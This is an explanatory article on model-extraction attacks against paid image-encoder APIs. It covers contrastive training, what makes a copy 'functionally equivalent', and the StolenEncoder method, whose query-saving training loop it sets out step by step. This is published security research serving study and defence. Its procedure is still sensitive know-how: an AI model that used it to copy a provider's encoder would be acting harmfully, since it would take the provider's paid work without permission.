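# Stealing pre-trained image encoders offered as a service: attack methods, functional equivalence and defences

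## What is an image encoder, and how can one be stolen through an API?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector, embedding or representation. It gives similar pictures similar vectors but does not name what is in the pictures. Other programs use the vectors to search, sort or classify them. Several companies run image encoders on their own servers and sell the vectors through an API, which lets a customer's software send a picture and get its vector back. A customer who stores enough vectors can use them to train a second encoder that behaves much like the first. Security researchers call this model stealing or model extraction, and since 2022 they have shown that it works on image encoders, including one that a company was selling at the time.

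### From a picture to a classifier

The length of the feature vector depends on the network. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022), the encoders for very small images return 512 numbers, and a larger encoder built on ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, returns 2,048.

Suppose a firm wants to sort photographs of traffic signs into 43 kinds. Training a whole network for this takes a lot of labelled photographs. If the firm has access to an encoder, it can instead run its labelled photographs through the encoder to get a vector for each, then train a small model, called the downstream classifier, to predict the label from the vector. This classifier is often a single linear layer, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. *StolenEncoder*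 (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly bigger one, with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. To classify a new photograph, the firm gets its vector from the encoder and runs the classifier on that vector. The encoder doesn't change, so the same one can be used for traffic signs, house numbers and clothing.

So small a classifier is enough because the encoder has already done most of the work. The best-known demonstration comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, who trained an encoder without any labels and put a linear classifier on top. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 kinds of object, the classifier was right 76.5% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-50 that had learned from labels throughout. (It took a network four times as wide to get there. At the ordinary width the figure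 was 69.3%.)

### Contrastive pre-training

Many of the encoders in the theft experiments were trained with SimCLR, a contrastive learning method from Chen and colleagues. Contrastive learning requires a large set of images, which don't need labels.

Training proceeds in batches. From each of the $N$ pictures in a batch, the program makes two altered versions, or views, by augmentation: it cuts out a random part and resizes it, sometimes flips it, shifts the colours and adds blur. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector $h$. A second, much smaller network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$, of 128 numbers in the default set-up. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same picture, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

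$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

The task is to pick out a view's partner from all the other views in the batch. At the default batch size of 4,096 pictures, the candidates are the partner and 8,190 views of other pictures. The loss is small when the view is much closer to its partner than to any other candidate. In a batch of only two pictures, and so four views, the loss is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, if all the views are equally similar to one another. If the partner's similarity is 1, the other two have similarity 0 and the temperature is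 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.24.

This is also why the vectors change little when someone crops or tints a picture. The two views of a picture differ in crop and tint, so a network whose output depended heavily on either would give the views very different vectors and incur a high loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards what the two views share, which is mostly the content. The other pictures are also necessary, because without them a network could make every pair match perfectly by giving the same vector to everything.

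The choice of augmentations matters. When Chen and colleagues used only cropping, two crops of the same picture usually had nearly the same mix of colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. Adding colour shifts prevented this.

The loss acts on $z$, the projection head's output, but after training the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder, whose output $h$ is more sensitive to augmentation. Chen and colleagues trained small networks to predict which alteration a picture had undergone. With four possible rotations, where chance is 25%, the networks were right 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% of the time from $z$. For telling an original from a version with added noise, where chance is 50%, the figures were 99.5% and 59.6%. So the feature vectors of a picture and its altered copy are similar, but they still carry clear traces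 of the alteration. StolenEncoder, the attack of Liu and colleagues, saves most of its queries by treating the two vectors as interchangeable, which is only approximately true.

SimCLR is one of several methods for training an image encoder. SimSiam, a later method, doesn't compare each picture with other pictures. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder on pictures paired with their captions.

### Selling vectors instead of labels

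A company may keep a good encoder on its own servers because training is expensive and a public release could help people misuse it. Liu and colleagues give deepfakes as an example of misuse, and note that OpenAI published its language models GPT and GPT-2 but offered the stronger GPT-3 only through an API. A provider that keeps its encoder private and returns vectors to paying users is offering an encoder as a service.

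With an ordinary prediction API, by contrast, the provider hosts a finished classifier, and the customer sends a picture and gets the answer to one fixed question. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of output: a label alone, a probability for each class, or either of these with an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the result. A ten-class classifier returns at most ten probabilities, whereas an encoder may return 2,048 numbers.

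An encoder also receives more queries from an honest customer than a classifier does, because the customer has to build its own classifier and so sends its training pictures as well as the ones it wants classified. For the traffic-sign collection that Liu and colleagues use, that means 39,209 training and 12,630 test images, or nearly 52,000 queries.

Several companies sell services of this kind in 2026. Google's documentation page *Gemini Embedding 2 model* describes a model that accepts images and lets customers choose an output of 128 to 3,072 numbers. Google Cloud's *Multimodal embeddings API* describes a separate product that returns up to 1,408 numbers, and lists image classification among its suggested uses. Amazon offers Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which returns vectors of 256, 384, 1,024 or 3,072 numbers. Cohere's *Unlocking the Power of Multimodal Embeddings* shows a program sending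 one picture to a model named embed-v5.0-pro and getting back a vector and a billing record for one image. Alibaba Cloud sells a model that returns 1,024 numbers, from its Beijing region only. Microsoft's cloud catalogue includes a model from the company Voyage that returns up to 2,048 numbers, according to Microsoft's *voyage-multimodal-3.5*. All of these models accept text as well as pictures, unlike most of the encoders that researchers have stolen in experiments. Some other embedding services, such as OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large*, accept only text.

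In 2022, Liu and colleagues attacked the paid service run by Clarifai, a computer-vision company. The service's vectors have 1,024 numbers, according to Clarifai's *General Image Embedding*. Clarifai has since agreed to license its core engineering staff and inference technology to Nebius, a cloud provider, according to its post *The Next Chapter* (2026).

### From stolen classifiers to stolen encoders

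The first attacks targeted prediction APIs. Dziedzic and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues for the basic idea, in which the attacker sends chosen inputs, records the outputs, and trains a local model on the pairs. This resembles knowledge distillation, a standard and legitimate way to compress a large network by training a smaller one on its outputs. The literature grew quickly, and Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers.

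In 2022 three groups studied how to steal image encoders. Liu and colleagues worked at Duke University, and Dziedzic and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The third group, Sha, He and colleagues, wrote *Can't Steal?* at the German security research centre CISPA and at Salesforce. Liu and colleagues call their attack the first of its kind, and Sha and colleagues also describe themselves as pioneers.

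The older attacks needed changes to work well on encoders, because a loss that measures whether two labels match is of little use for measuring how far apart two vectors are. The obvious extension is to treat each returned vector as a label and train the copy to reproduce it. This works, but Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues both got better copies with methods designed for encoders.

Dziedzic and colleagues suspected that encoders would be easier to steal than classifiers because each answer reveals much more. Sha and colleagues tested this with an encoder and a classifier, both trained on the image collection CIFAR10. They tried to copy the classifier from its labels and the encoder from its vectors, and measured agreement, the share of test images on which the copy and the original lead to the same answer. When the attacker's queries were CIFAR10 images, agreement was 0.712 for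 the classifier and 0.785 for the encoder. When the queries were photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR10's animals and vehicles, agreement was 0.192 for the classifier and 0.507 for the encoder. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 0.1, so the copied classifier had learned very little.

The comparison somewhat favours encoder theft. After copying the encoder, Sha and colleagues trained a final linear layer on real labels for the task, whereas the copied classifier learned only from the target's outputs. Those labels probably account for some of the gap. However, anyone who steals an encoder to use it will normally have labels for their own task, so the advantage would exist in practice too.

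### What the attacker knows and wants

In all three papers the attacker is in the position of an ordinary customer, who sends pictures and receives vectors. The attacker cannot see the weights of the target encoder or any of its inner workings, an arrangement that researchers call black-box access. (Oliynyk and colleagues set apart another family of attacks, which read a model's secrets from a machine's power draw, electromagnetic emissions or memory timing. Those attacks need a different kind of access, and they aim at the exact architecture or weights.)

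Besides the vectors, the attacker may know a lot about the encoder or almost nothing. Dziedzic and colleagues consider attackers with and without knowledge of the architecture, the training data, the augmentations and the loss function. Not knowing the architecture is not much of an obstacle in principle, because the attacker can choose a powerful network for the copy. Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-34 to copy a smaller ResNet-18. The provider's training method matters even less to their attack, since the attacker trains the copy to reproduce the vectors without repeating the contrastive training. The attacker learns the length of the target's vector from the first query.

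Liu and colleagues describe an attacker with two goals. The first is to steal an encoder that supports downstream classifiers about as accurate as those built on the target encoder, across different tasks. The second is to use few queries, because the provider may charge for each one. A successful attacker could open a rival paid service or stop paying for the original. Sha and colleagues add that a faithful copy is convenient for preparing further attacks. One such attack uses adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a model misclassify them. An attacker can craft them privately on the copy and then try them on the original.

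The attacker also needs pictures to send, the surrogate dataset. They need no labels. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which these pictures can relate to the ones the provider trained on:

1. The surrogate dataset is a subset of the original training data. This can happen when the provider gathered public pictures from the internet and the attacker does the same.
2. The surrogate dataset comes from the same distribution but shares no pictures with the training data. To simulate this for a CIFAR10 encoder, Liu and colleagues queried it with CIFAR10's test images, which they had held back from training.
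3. The surrogate dataset comes from a different distribution, because the training data is private and the attacker does not know what is in it.

The last case assumes the least about the attacker, and Liu and colleagues make it their default, using surrogate images from ImageNet. These images are still fairly similar to the target encoders' training data, because ImageNet contains photographs of a great many things and the encoders had also trained on photographs of everyday things. Sha and colleagues set a harsher test by querying with images of house numbers.

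### The image collections in the experiments

A handful of public datasets recur in this work, sometimes as the provider's training data, sometimes as the attacker's surrogate dataset and sometimes as the downstream task:

- **CIFAR10:** 60,000 tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
- **STL10:** 13,000 labelled photographs, also in ten classes, plus 100,000 unlabelled ones.
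- **SVHN:** about 99,000 labelled images of house-number digits from Google Street View.
- **GTSRB:** about 52,000 images of traffic signs in 43 classes.
- **MNIST:** 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits.
- **Fashion-MNIST:** 70,000 grey images of clothing and accessories in ten classes.
- **ImageNet:** about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, by far the largest and most varied of the seven.

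Some of these tasks are much better than others for judging the quality of a copy. Downstream classifiers built on Liu and colleagues' original encoders reach almost 98% accuracy on MNIST, so nearly any competent copy will score well there. On GTSRB, which they regard as the hardest of their four downstream tasks, classifiers built on the originals reach only 75% to 81%. Liu and colleagues also shrank every picture in their training and downstream datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than the photographs a paying customer would typically send.

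## When does a copy count as functionally equivalent to the original?

Liu and colleagues want a stolen encoder to keep the target encoder's "functionality", and Sha and colleagues use a similar word for what their attack steals. The word can mean at least four things. Let $f_t(x)$ and $f_s(x)$ be the vectors that the target and stolen encoders return for picture $x$. Let $g_t$ and $g_s$ be downstream classifiers trained on the target's and the stolen encoder's vectors, respectively, and let $y_i$ be the correct label of the $i$-th of $n$ test pictures. Let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise.

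1. Identical outputs: $f_s(x) = f_t(x)$ for every possible picture $x$.
2. Linear equivalence: $f_s(x) = A f_t(x)$ for every $x$, where $A$ is one fixed invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix can undo it.
3. High agreement: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_s(f_s(x_i)) = g_t(f_t(x_i))]$ is close to 1.
4. Similar accuracy: $\mathrm{SA} \approx \mathrm{TA}$, where stolen accuracy is $\mathrm{SA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_s(f_s(x_i)) = y_i]$ and target accuracy is $\mathrm{TA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = y_i]$.

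The list runs from strict to loose, and each criterion implies the next but not the reverse. Identical outputs are a special case of linear equivalence in which the matrix is the identity. Linearly equivalent encoders can support linear classifiers that agree on every input and are therefore equally accurate.

Two networks can have different weights and still produce identical outputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) considers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot recover the exact weights.

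Liu and colleagues judge their copies by accuracy, reporting TA, SA and the ratio SA/TA but not agreement. Sha and colleagues report both agreement and accuracy. Neither group scores the finished copy by the distance between its vectors and the target's, although Liu and colleagues train the copy to minimise that distance. They do so because a thief may not know at the time of the theft which tasks the copy will serve, so the training loss can't refer to any task. They assume that if the vectors are similar for every input, classifiers built on them will be similarly accurate.

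### Different vectors, same information

Similar vectors are enough for similar accuracy, but they aren't necessary. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers for each image, and a copy returns the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The distance between these two vectors is $\sqrt{7^2 + 1^2} \approx 7.07$, which is more than the length of either one, and their cosine similarity is $(3 \cdot (-4) + 4 \cdot 3)/25 = 0$, so the copy looks like a failure by both measures.

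A linear classifier on the original encoder that scores a class with the weights (1, 0) gives this picture a score of 3. Rotating the weights too, to (0, 1), gives the copy's vector the same score. This works for every picture and every set of weights, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. For a general invertible matrix, the classifier's weights need the inverse change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains this for the layers inside a network.

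Whether this freedom is harmless depends on what the customer does with the vectors. Suppose three pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The third picture is the nearest to the first. If a copy multiplies the second coordinate of every vector by 10, the third picture moves to (0, 10) and the second becomes the nearest. A linear classifier can compensate by dividing one weight by 10, but a search for the nearest picture has no weights to adjust. *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) makes the same distinction between linear classifiers and nearest-neighbour methods. Rotations are safe for both, since they preserve all distances.

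A thief who plans to train new classifiers therefore needs only something like linear equivalence. A firm that has already stored a million of the provider's vectors, and wants to switch to a copy without redoing the work, needs nearly identical outputs or at least the matrix that converts one set of vectors into the other. (Defenders can use the same freedom, by transforming the vectors differently for each user.)

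### Equal accuracy, different answers

Two classifiers can each be 80% accurate on 100 test pictures but agree on only 60 of them, if one is wrong on pictures 1 to 20 and the other on pictures 21 to 40. If they made the same mistakes on the same 20 pictures, they would agree on all 100. In general, two classifiers with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree on at least a fraction $a + b - 1$ of the pictures and at most $1 - |a - b|$.

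These bounds show that SA/TA does not determine how often the two classifiers agree. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the classifier for house numbers was right 56.97% of the time on the target encoder and 73.50% on the stolen one, a ratio of 129%. The copy is more useful than the original for this task, but the two classifiers could disagree on anywhere from 16.5% to almost 70% of the pictures. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, both accuracies are close to 98%, so the classifiers must agree on more than 95% of the pictures, however different the encoders' vectors are.

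Jagielski and colleagues base their account of model theft on the difference between accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of the copy's answers that are correct, and fidelity is the share that match the target's answers on the distribution of inputs the attacker cares about. Fidelity measured only on final labels is the same as agreement. The two goals conflict when the target is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the target's mistakes.

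*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the conflict between fidelity and accuracy with a line meant to separate crosses from dots that leaves four points on the wrong side. A copy that misplaces the same four points has high fidelity, while one that corrects them has higher accuracy. Someone who only wants to stop paying for the service should prefer the corrected line, but someone studying the target in order to attack it later should prefer the faithful one.

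The conflict is less direct for an encoder because its feature vectors are neither right nor wrong. Mistakes appear only once someone trains a classifier on them.

### Why training does not produce an exact copy

Jagielski and colleagues define functionally equivalent extraction as producing a copy whose outputs match the original's on all inputs, including ones that look nothing like real data. They prove that this is infeasible in the worst case. If each input number can take $p$ values, a two-layer network with a width of $3k$ can output zero everywhere except on a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the possible inputs, and an attacker may need on the order of $p^k$ queries to find that region. Pixels usually take 256 values, so at $k = 4$, a network 12 units wide could require about 4.3 billion queries.

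Checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even with access to the weights of both, and no known method does it quickly for all networks. So in general nobody can certify that two encoders have identical outputs, and all practical evidence comes from testing them on sample inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a result from Das and colleagues about learning to copy deep networks with random weights. If the learner has access only to noisy averages over its data, the number of samples it needs for a faithful copy grows exponentially with the network's depth. This applies to gradient descent, the usual way to train a network.

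Specially built and random networks may be much harder to copy than trained ones, so Jagielski and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, the collection of clothing pictures. In the most favourable case the copy started from the same random weights as the target and saw the training pictures in the same order, which left only small irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. Fidelity on the test pictures was still only 93.7%. With a different start and a different order it was 93.4%. (The models were about 90% accurate.)

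The copies matched the original much less often on inputs other than ordinary images. When the copy's initial weights and training-data order differed from the original's, fidelity was 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the report also states which images were used to measure it.

The 93% ceiling probably doesn't apply to encoders, because a vector of 512 numbers constrains a copy far more than a label or ten probabilities do. But encoder training also involves randomness, which is a good reason to expect a trained copy to be close to the target but not identical.

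### Recovering the weights directly

An attacker can also copy a network with little or no training. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so as the input moves along a straight line, the output follows straight segments, with a bend wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues locate these bends with queries. The change in slope at a bend gives the weights of the unit responsible, up to scale and sign. After determining the signs, they solve for the last layer with linear algebra.

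For digit classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the recovered network gave the same answer as the target on all 10,000 test digits. At 100,000 parameters, it differed on two. Recovery took about 150,000 queries for the smallest network and about 1.2 million for the largest of these.

An attacker trains an imitation until its outputs are similar to the original's on the pictures the attacker sent. Recovery aims to reconstruct the function itself, so the copy also matches the original on untested inputs. But recovery needs very precise raw outputs and works only on networks with a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, the attacker can't easily tell which layer a bend in the function comes from, and small errors in the early layers grow in the later ones. Recovery therefore doesn't work on the ResNet-18 encoders that Liu and colleagues copied, which have 11.2 million parameters in many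 layers.

Researchers have since improved recovery, mostly for classifiers that return only a label. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding such a unit switched off gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a method that recovers all the signs in polynomial time.

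Recovering a whole deep network remains difficult. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) assumed access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, they recovered 51 to 57 units when the network used Leaky ReLU activations and none when it used ordinary ReLU. The attacks on image encoders by Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues all train imitations instead.

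### Comparing two sets of vectors

Since a good copy's vectors may be rotated, comparing them number by number is a poor test. Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes as one of the most widely used measures for this purpose. Run the same pictures through both encoders, and stack the vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$. Subtract the average from each column. Then

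$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA builds a table for each encoder of how similar every picture is to every other, and then compares the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

A copy whose vectors are all rotated by 90 degrees has a CKA score of exactly 1. But if four images have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a copy multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the score is only about 0.71, even though every linear classifier on the original vectors has an exact equivalent on the copy's. CKA therefore tests for a match up to rotation, reflection and overall scale, which is stricter than linear equivalence.

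Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that stays the same when the vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix is useless once the vectors are at least as long as the number of test pictures. With 1,000 pictures and 2,048 numbers per vector, some matrix will almost certainly fit any encoder's vectors to any other's exactly. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which directions vary most.

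A high CKA score shows similarity only on the sampled pictures, unless that sample is enough to determine the rest, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. It also doesn't guarantee that two encoders are interchangeable in a search engine. In a 2024 comparison of text encoders by Caspari and colleagues, described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026), models with similar representations still retrieved largely different documents in their top ten results.

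Sha and colleagues plot 1,000 vectors from each encoder in two dimensions and compare the patterns by eye. Vectors from the encoder stolen with Cont-Steal, their contrastive attack, form much the same pattern as the target's. This suggests that the two encoders are similar, but the plot doesn't provide a similarity score.

### When two encoders must match

Two encoders can also be linearly equivalent without any theft. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that choose an answer $y$ for an input $x$ from a set $S$ with probability

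$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y' \in S} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $g$ assigns a vector to each answer. Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do some contrastive methods.

Suppose two such models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, always give the same probabilities. Divide the probability of answer $a$ by that of answer $b$ in each model. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

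$$(g'(a) - g'(b))^\top f'(x) = (g(a) - g(b))^\top f(x)$$

If the vectors have $M$ numbers, $M$ such equations from different pairs of answers can be solved for $f'(x)$, as long as the difference vectors are linearly independent in both models. The solution shows that $f'(x)$ is a fixed invertible matrix times $f(x)$.

The proviso, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, requires at least $M + 1$ possible answers. Testing a stolen encoder with a ten-class linear classifier yields only nine independent equations, so even perfect agreement on all the classifier's probabilities fixes only nine combinations of the 512 numbers in a vector. Linear classifiers for all four of Liu and colleagues' downstream tasks would fix at most 69 combinations.

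There are stronger theorems for contrastive learning. As *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts, Zimmermann and colleagues proved in 2021 that the InfoNCE family of losses, which includes SimCLR's, recovers the underlying factors of the data up to an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection). However, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proof assumes something about the augmentations that nobody can check without already knowing those factors.

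These theorems concern the vector that enters the loss, which in SimCLR is the projection head's output, but a provider's customers receive the vector from the layer before it. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers by allowing an error, so that two encoders nearly match if $\lVert f - r \circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon$ for some simple map $r$, such as a rotation. The size of $\epsilon$ depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances, which is difficult to measure.

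The theorem of Roeder and colleagues holds only when the probabilities are exactly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose probabilities can be made arbitrarily close while their vectors stay far from any linear match. They saw something similar in practice when they trained the same network twice on CIFAR10, with vectors of two numbers. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run and between the cars and the horses in the other. A correlation score between the two runs' vectors, which would be 1 if they were linearly equivalent, was 0.55.

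Wider networks gave more similar vectors in the synthetic tests, so the vectors of large encoders may differ less than those in this example. Still, similar behaviour on one task is weak evidence that two encoders have similar vectors. Similar vectors also don't prove that one encoder was copied from the other, because independent training can produce them.

### What the link between agreement and accuracy is worth

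Sha and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rise together across their attacks. A straight line through the origin describes the relation, with accuracy equal to 0.940 times agreement. On this line, an agreement of 0.785 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.74. They conclude that agreement can serve as a measure of success as well as accuracy.

Part of this is arithmetic, because a copy that agrees with a correct target is also correct. If the target is right on 94% of the pictures where the two agree, and the copy is seldom right when they disagree, the slope will be about 0.94. The slope would then mostly reflect how good the target is at the task, and it can't be the same for every stolen encoder. A perfect copy has an agreement of 1 and the same accuracy as the target. In the same paper, an encoder trained on CIFAR10 supports an accuracy of only about 49% on house numbers, so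 a perfect copy of it would also have an accuracy of about 49% on that task, far below the line.

The finding does support using accuracy to rank copies made by similar attacks and tested on the same task, since the more accurate copy probably also agrees more with the original. Inferring a single copy's agreement from its accuracy is much riskier, especially when the copy is more accurate than the original.

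High agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline. Sha and colleagues train both final layers on the correct labels, which makes the two classifiers more likely to give the same answers whether or not one encoder is a copy. If two unrelated encoders each support 90% accuracy, their classifiers must agree on at least 80% of the pictures. It would be more informative to report how far a stolen encoder's agreement with the original exceeds that of an independently trained encoder with the same accuracy.

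### What a faithful copy is good for

Fidelity matters most to an attacker who wants to use the copy to prepare adversarial examples, because these are more likely to fool the original when the two models are similar. When Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks almost exactly, every adversarial example that fooled a copy also fooled its original. Oliynyk and colleagues use "transferability" for the share of adversarial examples fooling the copy that also fool the original. They list it with accuracy and fidelity as the three common measures of a successful theft, and complain that many papers report too few of them.

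A faithful copy also helps with membership inference, working out whether a particular picture was in the training data. According to Jagielski and colleagues, this works better when the copy reproduces the target's confidence as well as its answers. They add that an attacker with a functionally equivalent copy can look inside it for traces of attributes unrelated to the task.

Raelijohn and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which text encoder a search system uses could reconstruct private text from its vectors and plant documents in its results. At least one reconstruction attack they describe relies on a linear map between the attacker's vectors and the target's, so linear equivalence would be enough for it. Adversarial examples are more demanding because they depend on how the copy behaves on slightly altered pictures, where the Fashion-MNIST copies were much less faithful.

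## How does StolenEncoder copy an encoder with one query per image?

In StolenEncoder, an attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2022, the attacker queries the target encoder once for each surrogate image and stores the vector it returns. The attacker then trains the copy to produce that vector for both the original image and randomly altered versions of it. With 2,500 images and 100 rounds of training, the copy learns from 250,000 altered images that the attacker never has to send to the provider. Later work builds on the idea, and *BESA* (2025), an attack on providers that deliberately alter their vectors, describes StolenEncoder as pioneering.

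### Matching the stored vectors

Let $D$ be the surrogate dataset, $|D|$ the number of images in it, and $d$ the distance between two vectors. Liu and colleagues use the standard Euclidean distance. The simplest loss for training a copy is

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

This is the average distance between the target's and the copy's vectors for the same image. The target's vectors don't change, so the attacker needs only $|D|$ queries, however long training lasts.

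The weakness of $L_1$ is overfitting. For 2,500 images, each with a 512-number vector, the attacker has 1.28 million numbers to match, but even a ResNet-18 has 11.2 million adjustable weights. A network that large can reproduce the stored vectors closely and still return poor vectors for images outside its training set. More surrogate images would help, but each one requires another query.

### Reusing one vector for many altered images

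Augmentation is the usual remedy for overfitting. Let $A(x)$ be a randomly altered version of image $x$, drawn afresh every time. Ideally, the attacker would also minimise

$$L_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(A(x)), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

so that the copy matches the target on altered images too. The trouble is that the attacker doesn't have $f_t(A(x))$ and must query the target to get it. Every epoch, or pass through the dataset, produces a new altered version of each image. After $e$ epochs the attacker has sent $|D|$ original images and $e|D|$ altered ones, which makes $(e+1)|D|$ queries. For 2,500 images and 100 epochs, that is 252,500.

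Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar vectors to different versions of an image. Liu and colleagues therefore replace $f_t(A(x))$ with $f_t(x)$, which the attacker already has:

$$L_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

The total number of queries falls to $|D|$, or 2,500. The full loss is $L = L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the altered images.

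The triangle inequality limits how much this substitution can change the loss. Let

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_t(A(x))\big)$$

be the average distance that the target's own vector moves when someone alters an image. Then $|L_2 - L_2'| \le \delta$ for the same set of altered images. If the target ignores the alterations completely, $\delta$ is zero and the two losses are identical.

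If $\delta$ isn't zero, a perfect copy of the target would have an $L_2$ of $\delta$, while a network that returned $f_t(x)$ for every altered version of $x$ would have an $L_2$ of zero. So the training favours a copy that is less sensitive to alterations than the target. This does little harm to an attacker who wants accurate downstream classifiers, and might even help, but it makes the copy less useful for preparing adversarial examples.

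An attacker could also estimate $\delta$ cheaply. Querying altered versions of 100 of the images would add only 4% to a budget of 2,500.

### The training loop

1. Send each surrogate image to the API once and store the vector that comes back.
2. Set up a new network whose output is as long as the target's vectors.
3. Take a small batch of surrogate images and make one random alteration of each.
4. Run the original and the altered version through the copy, and measure the distance from each output to the stored vector.
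5. Average the distances, giving weight $\lambda$ to those for the altered versions, and adjust the copy's weights slightly to reduce the result.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the copy has seen every image, which completes one epoch, and continue for the chosen number of epochs.

After step 1, the attacker has no further contact with the provider. The provider also does not receive many near-duplicates of the same image, which might have looked suspicious.

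### How much the altered images help

Liu and colleagues tested the substitution with an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a surrogate dataset of 2,500 images and traffic signs (GTSRB) as the downstream task. Without augmentation, stolen accuracy was 51.50%. Adding $L_2$ raised it to 79.17%. Replacing $L_2$ with $L_2'$, which requires querying the target encoder for the real vectors of the altered images, gave 79.11%. The last two results differ by about eight of the 12,630 test images, so the 250,000 extra queries had no meaningful benefit in this experiment.

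Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, reran both versions of the attack while developing their own. They also attacked an encoder trained on CIFAR10, using 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. The table gives the stolen accuracy as a percentage of the target accuracy.

| Downstream task | Original images only | StolenEncoder |
|---|---|---|
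| MNIST | 96.16 | 98.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.52 | 95.91 |
| SVHN | 68.26 | 92.01 |
| CIFAR10 | 63.36 | 79.03 |
| STL10 | 60.25 | 76.29 |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 45.40 | 68.78 |
| GTSRB | 20.34 | 63.70 |

Augmentation helped on every task. The gain was largest on traffic signs and small on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the copy did well even without augmentation. With augmentation, 100 epochs took 5.5 minutes instead of 3.9.

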